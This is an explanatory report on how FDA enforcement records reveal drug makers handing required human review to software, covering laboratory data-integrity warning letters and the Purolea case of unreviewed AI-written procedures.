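# What Enforcement Records Show About How Organizations Quietly Hand Oversight to Automation

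## What enforcement records are and what they can show

Many rules in medicine, finance and law require a particular person to check, approve or investigate something before it goes ahead. A drug company may not sell a batch of tablets until its quality staff have reviewed the batch's production records, and a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. Software now does much of the reading, sorting and calculating around such decisions. In some organizations it now also makes the decision, even though the rule or written procedure still assigns it to a person. Most of the public evidence for this comes from enforcement records, the documents in which a regulator, auditor or court describes what it found an organization did wrong.

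An *undeclared hand-off* occurs when software in practice makes a decision or check that a rule, or the organization's own procedure, assigns to a person. Suppose a tablet maker's procedure requires a reviewer to read and sign every batch record. The reviewer has 30 hours a week for 60 records, or half an hour each. The firm then grows to 600 records a week and installs a program that marks each one green or red. With only three minutes per record, the reviewer opens the red ones and signs the green ones unread. The procedure hasn't changed and every record is still signed, but the program now decides which batches pass.

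This invented firm illustrates several terms that recur in the later cases. Its *review capacity*, the reviewer time available divided by the number of items to review, has fallen tenfold. Its *override rate*, the share of the program's outputs that human reviewers change or reject, may well be zero for green records. A zero could mean that the program is always right, or that the reviewer shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A manager could test for this with a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it.

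The same firm could have chosen *declared delegation*, in which software makes the decision openly, under written conditions that the regulator accepts. It would have rewritten the procedure, tested the program, and named the person who handles the red records. The program, the workload and even the error rate might be the same either way, but only declared delegation gives someone outside the firm an occasion to ask whether the program is good enough.

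### A drug plant and its paperwork

Drug manufacturing is a convenient place to start because US law regulates how firms make drugs as well as the drugs themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the manufacturing rules, called *current good manufacturing practice* (CGMP), which are in parts 210 and 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In draft guidance on how firms should answer inspection findings, FDA (2026) restates that a drug counts as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to CGMP. Failing to carry out a required review can therefore be a violation even if an investigator finds no defective drug.

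A plant makes drugs in batches, and each batch has a record of the materials, machine settings, test results and the people who did each step. The *quality unit* is the group that must approve procedures and review batch records before release. When a test fails or a discrepancy is unexplained, the firm must investigate thoroughly and write down its conclusions. All of this depends on *data integrity*, the requirement that records be complete, accurate, made at the time and traceable to a person. Electronic record systems should keep an *audit trail*, a computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. The log can help reveal undeclared hand-offs because it includes the time of each electronic approval. For example, forty approvals within one minute would be visible in the log even if the forms looked complete.

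Failures in this human work are common. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 lists three frequent inspection citations behind the agency's refusals to approve products because of the condition of a plant: failure to review discrepancies or batch failures thoroughly, a quality unit whose duties or procedures the firm had not written down or did not follow, and a third concerning microbiological contamination. But either of the first two citations can result from a reviewer who was overworked, was dishonest, or had in practice been replaced by a program, so identifying undeclared hand-offs requires reading the text of each letter, not just counting citations.

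### From inspection to courtroom

If FDA investigators see conditions that they judge may violate the law, they give the firm a *Form FDA 483*, a list of their observations, at the end of the inspection. The form began as a protection for industry. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483*, quotes ex-official Howard Sklamberg, who traces it to companies' lobbying for written notice of violations. According to FDA's published questions and answers, investigators note only what they saw, leave out matters of uncertain significance, and do not attempt a complete list. The agency, rather than the investigators, decides whether a condition breaks the law, and according to FDA's *Inspection Classification Definitions*, it may change an inspection's classification on review.

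The firm may respond to a Form 483 but does not have to. If the response arrives within 15 business days, FDA plans to review it in detail before deciding what to do next. A later response will not ordinarily delay a warning letter. A firm that disagrees with an observation can dispute it with the investigators on site, include evidence in its written response, and take remaining concerns to the agency's ombudsman. A Form 483 read alone therefore gives the account of trained investigators before the firm has replied.

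The agency then sorts the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means inspectors found no violations, "voluntary action indicated" means the violations were too minor for the agency to act on, and "official action indicated" means they were serious. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) describes the classes this way for clinical trials, and FDA uses the same labels for drug plants.

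A serious finding may lead to a *warning letter*, a published FDA letter telling a firm which violations it must correct. More people review a warning letter than a Form 483. Under FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 4* (2024), the agency's drug center must agree to any letter that charges a drug maker with CGMP violations, and it receives the Form 483, the inspection report and any reply from the firm. FDA calls the letter "informal and advisory". It does not commit the agency to enforcement, and FDA does not regard it as a final action on which anyone can sue. FDAnews' *FDA Warning Letters Are Not Final Actions, Court Rules* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The firm had a chance to object before the letter went out, but no judge has tested the facts in it.

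The next stage involves the courts. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 6* explains that in a seizure, the government sues the goods themselves; the owner may defend them, but if no proper claimant appears, the government wins by default. A seizure can cover anything from one lot to the whole contents of a building, but only goods that already exist. An injunction governs the firm's future conduct, and according to FDLI's *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (2020), it can stop all interstate shipments of products made under unlawful conditions. The two sides often negotiate the terms and submit them to a court as a consent decree. If they cannot agree, the government ordinarily files its complaint and asks the court to impose the injunction.

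FDA does not send a warning letter for every violation it finds. It generally sends no letter if it concludes that the firm has already corrected the violations, and it may go straight to enforcement when violations are repeated, flagrant or dangerous. The manual treats deliberate false statements to the government, which are felonies, as unsuitable for warning letters. The published letters therefore underrepresent firms thatquickly fixed a lapse in oversight and firms that lied about one.

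### Settlements, audits and court sanctions

Financial regulators more often publish a *consent order*, a settlement in which a firm accepts a regulator's order, usually without admitting or denying the findings. They may negotiate the wording, and the regulator never has to prove the facts in a hearing. A detail may be missing from the order because it was false or because the firm made a concession to have it removed.

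A firm's silence or denial after settling is also weak evidence of whether the findings are true. From 1972, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, settled only with parties who agreed not to deny its allegations in public. It dropped that condition on 18 May 2026, in a release reproduced in Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026) explains that firms can still settle without admitting the allegations, and that the SEC will neither enforce existing no-deny agreements nor reopen a case when a firm breaks one. If an SEC order predates the change, the firm's silence cannot be taken as agreement with the findings, because the settlement required it. A denial issued now shows little either, because the SEC will not reopen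 the case over it.

A government auditor compares a public body's files with what the law requires, usually shows the body a draft, and prints its reply, so readers can see which facts are in dispute. If the auditor drew the files at random, the report can also give an error rate for that organization, which a warning letter almost never does. Court sanctions are the most openly contested of these documents. A judge who suspects misconduct in a filing normally orders the lawyer to explain, hears the answer, and makes findings on the record with reasons, and the lawyer can appeal. The findings concern only one filing or case, and the judge has little reason to ask how the rest of the firm works.

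### Who gets inspected, and how many letters follow

An enforcement record exists only if somebody checked. At the end of fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), FDA's catalogue listed 5,953 sites making drugs for the US market. FDA carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections that year, about one for every five sites. Of these and 61 more inspections by foreign partner agencies, 22% ended with no action indicated, 60% with voluntary action indicated and 18% with official action indicated.

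The 18% cannot be generalized to all plants, because FDA sends investigators where it expects trouble, and the reason for a visit strongly affects the result. In the clinical-trial inspections that Jung and colleagues studied, four-fifths of the 2,248 visits were made to check data behind a marketing application. Only 104 visits ended in an official-action letter, and 77% of those letters followed inspections "for cause", which are prompted by an existing suspicion. Since June 2025 FDA has also had an internal AI system, Elsa, which according to Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* (2025) helps identify high-risk plants from complaints, past findings and anomalies in compliance data. A plant whose software produces tidy, complete, signed records would presumably not stand out in such data.

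A firm's absence from the records doesn't show that it complies with the rules either. Around 2019, FDA set out to visit every drug plant it had never inspected and so had no inspection records for. A quarter of these firms failed to comply with CGMP, and the findings helped drive a surge in warning letters, according to Citeline's *First-Ever OTC Inspections Drove Surge Of FDA Warning Letters In FY 2019*.

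Even the number of plants depends on who is counting and why. The 5,953 sites include 1,704 makers of medical gases, which FDA left out of its earlier quality reports. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, written for Congress, lists 13,711 registered drug establishments, a total that includes blood and medicated animal feed establishments, among others. An analyst could more than halve any violation rate by dividing by 13,711 instead of 5,953.

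The number of letters FDA sends has varied between administrations. *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration* (Nguyen, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, 2013) covers 2,467 regulatory letters that FDA sent to drug companies between 1997 and 2011. The yearly average was 242.8 in President Clinton's second term, 120.4 under President Bush and 177.7 in President Obama's first three years. From late 2001 the government required FDA's chief counsel to approve every draft letter, and the totals dropped. A congressional committee later rejected the explanation that companies had begun to behave better, because the number of violations that inspectors observed had stayed stable. FDA replied that it was pursuing fewer but legally stronger cases.

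Most of that fall came in milder notices, many of them about advertising, so the study is less relevant to manufacturing than its headline averages make it seem. The letters from FDA's district offices are more relevant because they generally followed inspections. They averaged 101 a year in the Clinton period and about 72 in the Bush period. They also varied widely within a single administration, from 81 in 2006 to 29 in 2007 and 85 in 2008. Conditions in American drug plants are unlikely to have changed that much from year to year.

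Recent totals need the same care. *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) shows that FDA's drug quality inspections recovered after the pandemic from 522 in fiscal 2022 to 766 and then 972. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) separates warning letters that followed an inspection from those FDA wrote after looking at a website, a label or requested documents. Reed Smith's lawyers took their totals from FDA's public dashboard, which uses a broader definition of a drug inspection than the quality report does.

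| Count | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug quality inspections | 972 | 1,248 | FDA |
| of these, in the US | 432 | 702 | FDA |
| of these, abroad | 540 | 546 | FDA |
| Drug inspections, wider definition | about 1,930 | about 1,900 | Reed Smith |
| Drug warning letters | 167 | 249 | Reed Smith |
| Drug and biologics warning letters | 190 | 303 | Hartmann and Oestreich |
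| of these, after an inspection | 111 | 135 | Hartmann and Oestreich |

Inspections rose by 28% or fell slightly, depending on the row. Letters rose by half or more, but only 24 of the 113 additional letters in Hartmann and Oestreich's count followed an inspection. Much of the rest came from campaigns against unapproved drugs and misleading advertising; on 9 September 2025 alone, FDA sent more than 60 letters. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the director of FDA's drug compliance office put manufacturing violations at 35% of the office's letters for the fiscal year. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 314 letters for calendar 2025, more than 120 of them to manufacturing facilities. FDA cut its workforce in April 2025, but Hartmann and Oestreich see no resulting drop in letters that year and credit a reorganization with speeding up processing.

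### What a reader can infer

One well-documented finding is enough to show that a mechanism occurs. If investigators describe a firm in which a program made a decision that the written procedure assigned to a person, then this can happen despite such a procedure. A judge's finding after a hearing is stronger evidence than a negotiated paragraph in a consent order, which is stronger than a line on a Form 483 that the firm has not yet answered. Good records also show which log, timestamp, email or interview contradicted the official account. The warning letter to Purolea, a drug maker that let AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction) write its procedures, is useful for this reason even though it concerns one company.

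Frequency is another matter. Let *N* be the number of organizations with an undeclared hand-off, *p* the chance that an inspector visits one of them in a given period, *d* the chance that the inspector recognizes the hand-off, and *r* the chance that the agency then publishes a finding about it. The expected number of records is

*R* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*.

A reader can count *R*. For drug plants, *p* is very roughly one in five a year, ignoring how visits are targeted. Nobody has measured *d* or *r* for undeclared hand-offs, and the estimate depends heavily on both. Suppose there are ten records in a year and *r* is one half. If inspectors recognize half of the hand-offs they meet, so that *d* is also one half, the ten records imply about 200 organizations. If they recognize one in fifty, the records imply about 5,000. The lower value of *d* is plausible because inspectors write down only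 what they saw, and an undeclared hand-off leaves the same signatures they would expect to see.

The same arithmetic applies to trends. If letters about unreviewed software output doubled next year, hand-offs might have doubled, or FDA might have trained its investigators to ask about software, which would raise *d* and leave *N* unchanged.

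## Drug laboratories: electronic records that nobody reviewed

Laboratory instruments keep detailed electronic records, which inspectors can compare with the paper records that a reviewer signed. FDA investigators have done this at many firms and in some cases found that the quality unit had released batches without opening the electronic data. These cases are good evidence that reviewers can keep signing without doing the required review. They are weaker evidence of software taking over a decision, because an analyst or operator usually chose which results the reviewer would see.

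### From the instrument to the released batch

In an invented example, a tablet is allowed to contain at most 0.50% of a certain impurity. An analyst dissolves a sample, records the weights in a laboratory notebook and puts a vial of the solution into a numbered position in a high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) instrument. The instrument pumps some of the solution through a tube packed with fine particles. The ingredients travel at different speeds, so they reach a detector one after another, and each appears as a peak on a curve called a chromatogram.

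The software saves the curve as a raw electronic file, along with the user's name, the time and the settings. It calculates amounts by drawing a baseline under each peak and measuring the area between the two. The analyst can move the baseline and process the same file again. Raising the baseline under an impurity's peak reduces the measured area, which lowers the reported amount of that impurity.

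The analyst then prints a report with one chromatogram and one number, copies the number into the test record and signs. A second person checks the laboratory record. The quality unit reviews it with the rest of the batch record and releases or rejects the batch.

Now suppose the first injection gives 0.56%, which fails. The analyst could inject the sample again until a result falls below the limit, raise the baseline until the same curve gives 0.49%, or delete the first file and present a later run as the original. In all three cases, the printout shows one chromatogram with a passing result. A reviewer who has only the printout can check the arithmetic, the limit and the signature, and will find nothing wrong. The failing result appears only in the list of electronic files, the processing history or the audit trail.

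The number of attempts matters because a pass means less after several failures. If a bad sample has a one-in-five chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *n* tests is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one test, 59% for four and 87% for nine.

### What the rules require of the reviewer

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency applies the manufacturing rules to electronic records. Four sections of part 211 are most relevant here.

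| Section | Basic duty | Application to electronic records |
|---|---|---|
| 211.22 | The quality unit approves or rejects drugs and checks production records for errors, under written procedures that it follows | The unit receives all the data, including results that the laboratory has invalidated |
| 211.68 | Only authorized staff change records; the firm checks computer output for accuracy and keeps complete backups | The firm can trace each change to one person |
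| 211.192 | The quality unit reviews production and control records before release, and the firm investigates unexplained discrepancies | The records include their audit trails |
| 211.194 | Laboratory records contain complete data from all tests, and a second person reviews them | The second person reviews the original electronic record |

The guidance is not binding, although the regulations it cites are. It recommends that whoever reviews a record also review the audit trails that capture changes to its data, and compares this to looking at cross-outs on paper. If the rules require the data to be reviewed before release, the audit trail needs to be reviewed by then too. For less critical logs, such as those showing an instrument's operating status, a firm may base the frequency of review on risk. The guidance therefore does not call for someone to read every line of every log for each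 batch, and regulators accept some forms of review by exception, in which software picks out the entries that a person needs to check.

An audit trail is useful only if the firm controls access to the system. If five analysts share one password, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted a file. FDA accepts shared accounts for viewing data, but not for second-person review, because the firm must be able to attribute that review to an individual. It also recommends giving administrator rights, including the power to alter files and settings, to someone who is not responsible for the content of the records.

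A printout from a simple device such as a balance can serve as the original record. FDA does not accept a printout in place of the electronic record when an analyst can reprocess the instrument's files. The laboratory must keep every reprocessed result, and it should record and explain aborted runs. FDA prohibits repeating tests until one passes, which it calls "testing into compliance".

FDA still listed the 2018 document as final guidance in mid-2026, and its recent warning letters continue to send firms to it.

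### Failed tests that never reached the reviewer

The simplest recent example, FDA's warning letter *Aspen Pharmacare Holdings Limited* (2025), involves production equipment rather than a laboratory instrument. A South African plant that made sterile eye products sterilized liquids by filtering them, then tested the filters to check that they were intact. On 25 July 2024, two operators ran the test nine times for one batch. Five tests failed, three were aborted and the last passed. On 8 August, two operators ran the test four times for another batch. It failed three times and then passed. In both cases the operators reported only the pass.

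The failing results were missing from the paper records because the operators had not printed or recorded them. The investigators presumably found them in the tester's electronic data, although the letter does not describe the search. According to FDA, neither the production department nor the quality unit reviewed the raw data and audit trails before releasing batches. The two incidents were two weeks apart, and the letter gives no starting date for the practice. When Aspen promised a full audit-trail review, FDA objected that the firm had not specified the period it would cover.

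A filter can fail such a test for an innocent reason, such as not being fully wet, and repeating the test may then be justified. But someone has to record and explain the failure. The letter does not establish whether the operators meant to deceive anyone. The failure of review is much clearer, because anyone who opened the data would probably have noticed the nine tests. The plant suspended production for the US market and FDA placed it on an import alert, but the letter also describes serious sterility problems, so those consequences cannot be attributed to the unread data alone.

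A French plant, Fareva Amboise, had a similar gap in its paper records. *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*, a trade summary of an April 2026 letter, describes repeated readings above the action limit in the plant's Grade A area, the cleanest zone. The plant could not produce the original printouts, and its batch records contained only retests with acceptable results. Employees could change system dates and alarm limits without restriction. A contractor had also deleted all the electronic data while calibrating the equipment, and the plant had no backup. Unlike at Aspen, a reviewer could no longer have found the failures by opening the data.

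### A laboratory with a place for unofficial runs

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) concerns a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois, which FDA inspected in October 2025. Analysts shared a username and password for the HPLC equipment that tested products for impurities, had administrator privileges, and could modify or delete data. Investigators found that the computer's recycle bin contained deleted files from gas chromatography, a related technique that separates vaporized substances. Some were from stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its quality over time.

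The laboratory also ran "trial injections", tests of real product samples that it left out of the official record. An analyst told investigators that one vial position in the HPLC instrument was for these runs. In one case the trial result and the official result both met the specification, and the laboratory reported the more favorable one. In another, trial injections on the gas chromatograph gave results outside the specification. The analyst injected the sample again, got an acceptable result and reported that. Nobody investigated the earlier results, and the notebook had no record of how the analyst had prepared those samples.

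Ava told FDA that the operator had violated company procedure by not recording the trial injection or telling a supervisor. That explanation fits poorly with the firm's gas chromatography procedure, which required a trial injection before each sequence, "only for information purposes", and excluded it from the raw data. Even a careful reviewer who followed that procedure would have had no reason to ask for the failing result. The HPLC procedure stopped requiring trial injections in 2022, but analysts kept making them.

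The evidence was in a system activity log, which listed active-ingredient test runs from the trial position between 12 October 2023 and 3 October 2025. FDA removed the number of entries from the published letter. The quality unit had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails or raw instrument data, so nobody was assigned to read the log.

Investigators also compared the records of an infrared spectrometer, an instrument that identifies a substance by the light it absorbs. A usage log and the test records showed drug testing between 23 and 30 September 2025, but the audit trail showed no activity in that period. An analyst said the system often crashed, which could explain the missing entries but does not prove that the tests took place. A routine comparison of these records would have revealed the discrepancy before the FDA visit.

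Another finding at Ava concerned only people. The firm's written procedure called for quality assurance staff independent of the quality control laboratory to approve finished products, but the quality control unit, on the laboratory's side of the organization, had been giving final approval since at least 2023. The firm said this was "likely" due to high turnover.

### Fabrication and absent review

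Some firms invent records. FDA's *International Laboratories Corp* (2025), a letter to a drug maker in Thailand, reports that the laboratory manager told investigators the firm had fabricated several laboratory investigations that never took place. A senior quality assurance manager confirmed that the firm did this to prepare for the FDA inspection. *FDA Warning Letter* summarizes a March 2026 case in which an investigator at an Indian contract laboratory found two garbage bags of torn analytical records, including chromatographic results. *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a firm submitted false logbooks to the agency.

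The managers in Thailand knew that nobody had investigated, and they wrote the records to mislead an inspector. Fabrication of this kind is ordinary fraud rather than an undeclared hand-off, because the managers had not come to rely on a system to investigate for them. Including these cases in a count of hand-offs would inflate it.

Falsification and missing review are hard to separate because the same letter often describes both. Analysts at International Laboratories could delete files and alter the date and time of tests, and investigators documented numerous deletions. The firm also could not produce any procedures for reviewing quality control data. Missing review makes falsification easier, and anyone falsifying records has a reason to avoid review. At Aspen and Ava, too, someone left out unwelcome results, whether from habit, under a bad procedure or on purpose.

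Whether the reviewer had access to the full data and opened it is a separate question from whether the person who made the record knew it was false or incomplete. At Aspen, the data existed and the operators knew about the failures, but the reviewers did not look at the data. The finding about the reviewers stands even if the operators were dishonest. At International Laboratories, a senior quality assurance manager knew about the fabrication, so a signature from that department could have reflected complicity rather than neglect.

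Even the well-documented lapses only partly fit the definition of an undeclared hand-off. The instruments produced results, people selected among them, and reviewers accepted the selection as complete. No program in these letters decided that a batch was acceptable, and nothing in them resembles Purolea's use of AI agents. The cases do show that a quality unit can keep approving batches from a summary without noticing, or without admitting, that it no longer sees the underlying evidence. A reviewer who read only the summary would face the same problem if a program had made the selection.

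### How often FDA cites these failures

FDA draws the concept of data integrity from ten sections of part 211, on matters such as backups, original records, complete test data and review. No section of the part covers data integrity by name, so anyone who counts data integrity letters has to decide which findings qualify.

*Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, gives counts that an FDA official presented for fiscal 2019 to 2021. *U.S. Sites Play Surprise Starring Role In FDA's Drug GMP Warning Letter* (Unger, 2020) describes a separate count for 2019 by the consultant Barbara Unger. *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) is a review of 2025 by three industry consultants. The table adds citations of the quality unit's duties (211.22)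 and of its record review and investigations (211.192), including figures for inspectors' Form 483s from RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*.

| Source and period | Population | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA via RAPS, fiscal 2019 | 99 manufacturing letters, without compounding pharmacies | Data integrity lapse, as FDA judged it | 32 (32%) |
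| Same, fiscal 2020 | 81 letters | Same | 24 (30%) |
| Same, fiscal 2021 | 82 letters | Same | 5 (6%) |
| Unger, fiscal 2019 | 111 manufacturing letters, without compounding pharmacies | Any data integrity component, as Unger judged it | 52 (47%) |
| Pazhayattil and colleagues, 1 January to 9 December 2025 | 85 letters to drug product makers | Data integrity concern, not defined | about 13 (15%) |
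| Pazhayattil and colleagues, same period | Same 85 letters | Citation of 211.192 | 22 (26%) |
| Hartmann and Oestreich, fiscal 2025 | 135 drug and biologics letters after inspections | Citation of 211.22 | 62 (46%) |
| Same | Same 135 letters | Citation of 211.192 | 47 (35%) |
| RAPS, fiscal 2024 | Form 483s to drug companies | Citations of 211.22(d) | 184 citations |
| Same | Same | Citations of 211.192 | 116 citations |

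The two counts for fiscal 2019 show how much the result depends on how letters are classified. Unger found 20 more data integrity letters than FDA did, although Unger's population had only 12 more letters. If that population included all 99 of FDA's letters, Unger must have classified at least eight of those as data integrity letters when FDA did not. Unger also put the share for fiscal 2016 at almost 80%, so comparing that figure with FDA's 32% for 2019 would greatly exaggerate the fall.

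The drop to 6% in fiscal 2021 has a different cause. During the pandemic, FDA relied heavily on product testing and remote records requests. Only about 22 of that year's 82 letters followed an inspection, compared with 79 of 81 the year before. If all the data integrity findings came from inspections, their share among inspection letters fell only from 30% to 23%. Laboratory tests of products such as hand sanitizer can detect contaminants but can't show whether a company deleted files. The FDA official drew a similar conclusion about the value of visiting sites in person.

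The share of letters that cite data integrity also depends on the kind of firm receiving them. The most common violation Pazhayattil and colleagues found, in 49 of 85 letters, was a failure to test the identity of ingredients. A firm that never runs a test has no failing result to hide, so a year with many such firms can have a low data integrity share even if manufacturing is poor. In *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections* (Craven, 2024), an FDA compliance officer calls data integrity the biggest problem investigators find. The officer also reported that 88% of the 60 manufacturing letters issued by May 2024 concerned over-the-counter drugs, a category that includes simple products such as hand sanitizer.

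The overall figure also depends on where the sites are. Pazhayattil and colleagues report data integrity concerns in 60% of letters to Indian sites, 21% to Chinese sites and 10% to American sites, which lower the overall figure because they received 59% of the letters. The Indian percentage is weak evidence about Indian laboratories in general, because it rests on fewer than ten letters with such concerns, all to sites that FDA had already judged deficient. For the same year, DSRV Intelligence's *FDA Data Integrity Enforcement Is Accelerating*, a vendor's article, puts the share of manufacturing letters that cite data integrity at over 60%, four times the consultants' estimate. A gap that wide is more likely to come from different populations or definitions than from disagreement about what the letters contain.

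Counting citations of a numbered section takes less judgment, but the counts still need careful reading. Sixteen of the 135 letters that Hartmann and Oestreich studied concerned clinical trials, which part 211 does not govern. Without them, the share citing 211.22 rises from 46% to 52%. Pazhayattil and colleagues reach 54 citations for 211.22 by adding separate entries for the section and its paragraphs. One letter may therefore count more than once, so 54 out of 85 is not a reliable share of letters.

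The Form 483 figures count observations rather than letters. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* notes that FDA's dataset does not represent every inspection. For fiscal 2025, the dataset held 2,837 drug citations across 316 provisions, and 211.22(d) was again among the most frequently cited. That provision covers both quality units that never wrote their procedures and those that wrote them but didn't follow them. Only the second group could include units that had handed oversight to automation. None of the data integrity counts separates absent review from fabrication, so we don't know how often electronic records go unread.

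### What FDA demands afterwards

FDA demands extensive work after such findings. It told Ava to commission an independent review of every trial injection from the previous five years, comparing the initial results with those the firm had used to release batches. Ava also had to reexamine out-of-specification results it had invalidated over three years, for products still on the US market and within their expiry dates. In effect, FDA asked outsiders to redo the review that the signatures were supposed to represent, and treated the signatures as weak evidence that anyone had checked.

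FDA also wanted to know who could change the data and who knew about it. It asked Ava for a list of all laboratory hardware and software, every user's privileges, and a plan to keep administrator rights from the people who run tests. A second qualified person must review each quality control test. FDA also requested interviews with current and former employees, preferably by a third party, and asked whether those responsible could still influence the firm's data. It wanted an assessment of the risks to patients and a commitment to annual audits by a consultant for at least two years.

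Much of this is standard text. Many of the same demands, in nearly the same words, appear in FDA's letter to International Laboratories, where managers had admitted fabrication. Pazhayattil and colleagues found a recommendation to hire a consultant in 87% of the letters they reviewed, so that recommendation is poor evidence of what went wrong at a particular firm. Specific demands are more informative, such as the five-year review of trial injections at Ava, or FDA's instruction that Aspen ensure it has procedures for reviewing critical electronic data, including filter tests.

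A retrospective review also depends on what the firm kept. Ava had not saved the chromatograms from its trial injections of active ingredients, and International Laboratories had not kept the original data for its raw materials and finished products. Retesting samples from old batches can show whether the drug is sound today, but it can't recover the original result that a reviewer should have seen before release.

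FDA repeatedly rejected plans that relied on better technology or training alone. Fareva bought equipment with electronic data capture and planned staff training. According to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*, FDA found this response insufficient because the firm had not strengthened supervision of current production or committed to checking batches it had already released. Ava disabled an automatic software update that it blamed for letting users bypass security settings, and FDA replied that the firm had not explained how management would make sure its corrections worked.

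The agency also told Ava, Aspen and International Laboratories to give their quality units the authority and resources they need, including for a complete final review of each batch. This is the closest the agency came to treating the problem as a lack of review capacity. But in none of the three letters did it ask how many records each reviewer handles, how long a review takes, or whether reviewers would catch an error planted as a test. A firm could meet the request for an audit-trail procedure by having the same overloaded reviewer sign an additional log.

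## Purolea: a drug maker that let AI agents write its procedures

AI agents wrote the documents that governed production at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, and FDA found that the firm had failed to review them. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, describes the case and follows an inspection from 28 to 30 October 2025. Only three paragraphs of the letter concern AI. The case differs from those of Aspen and Ava, where people chose which results a reviewer would see.

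### What the investigators found

Most of the letter covers problems that FDA often cites at small drug makers. An investigator saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas of the plant, and a loading-bay door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' own tests were reliable. The quality unit had not ensured that procedures existed, that staff followed them, or that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also judged two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, to be unapproved new drugs.

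The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the tests and limits that a drug or ingredient must meet. A master record lists the ingredients, quantities and steps for making a product. Staff work from a copy of it for each batch, so a mistake in it can recur in every batch.

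In the published letter, FDA blacked out what appears to be the name of the AI product. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), guessed that the product was a commercial off-the-shelf tool. FDA did not publish the firm's instructions to the agents or the date the firm began using them.

### Unreviewed documents and missing validation

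The first AI finding rests on 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA wrote that a firm that uses AI to draft these documents must review them to ensure they are "accurate and actually compliant with CGMP", and that Purolea's failure to review them was a violation. It did not object to the use of AI for drafting.

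FDA did not quote any faulty passage from the AI-written documents or explain whether approval signatures were missing or someone had signed without reading. Richardson told Eglovitch that the material was "completely inaccurate", which goes further than anything FDA published.

The second finding concerns process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. A firm that makes a skin cream, for example, might produce several full-size batches and sample the top, middle and bottom of the tank to show that the active ingredient is evenly mixed, which testing one finished jar can't establish. FDA investigators found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without the process validation that 21 CFR 211.100 requires. According to FDA, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told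 you it was required".

FDA wrote those words to the owner. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* opens with a first-person version in quotation marks, but the letter doesn't directly quote anyone at the firm. The validation FDA found missing concerned how Purolea made its drugs, not its software. The consultancy Exponent (2026) incorrectly reports that the letter required firms to validate any AI system they use.

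### Why the second finding goes further

A person can review an AI-written document only by comparing it with something else, such as the regulations, a validated process or their own training. If the firm's account is accurate, Purolea relied on the same AI agents for its drafts and its knowledge of the rules. The owner might still have noticed a wrong quantity or a step that did not suit the equipment. But nobody at the firm could have noticed that process validation was missing, because nobody knew to look for it.

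Suppose an AI agent leaves out one requirement in ten, and a trained reviewer independently overlooks one in ten. Together they miss about one in a hundred. But if the reviewer knows only the requirements the agent listed, the two still miss one in ten, the same as with no reviewer. A second reviewer who knew only that list wouldn't help either.

Hubmayr points out that a clean, professional procedure can leave out process validation without any sign that something is missing, and Exponent also considers omissions harder to find than errors. Hubmayr's term for the Purolea case, automation bias, fits only loosely because the firm apparently lacked the knowledge to catch the omission, however carefully it checked.

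Even a newcomer who read the cited regulation might not have learned that FDA expects process validation. Section 211.100 requires written procedures designed to assure a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity, but does not mention process validation by name. FDA treats validation as part of that duty, as it did again in *Island Kinetics Inc. dba Covalence Laboratories* (2026), a July letter to a firm that lacked validation data for all its over-the-counter drugs. Someone with manufacturing experience would know this.

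This finding is only as reliable as the firm's explanation, which FDA reported without publishing supporting evidence. An owner facing investigators has a reason to blame the software. The agent may have mentioned validation in an answer that nobody read, or the owner may never have asked what the law required. The chat history, if the firm kept one, could settle this, but FDA does not mention having seen it.

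### Did AI cause the failure?

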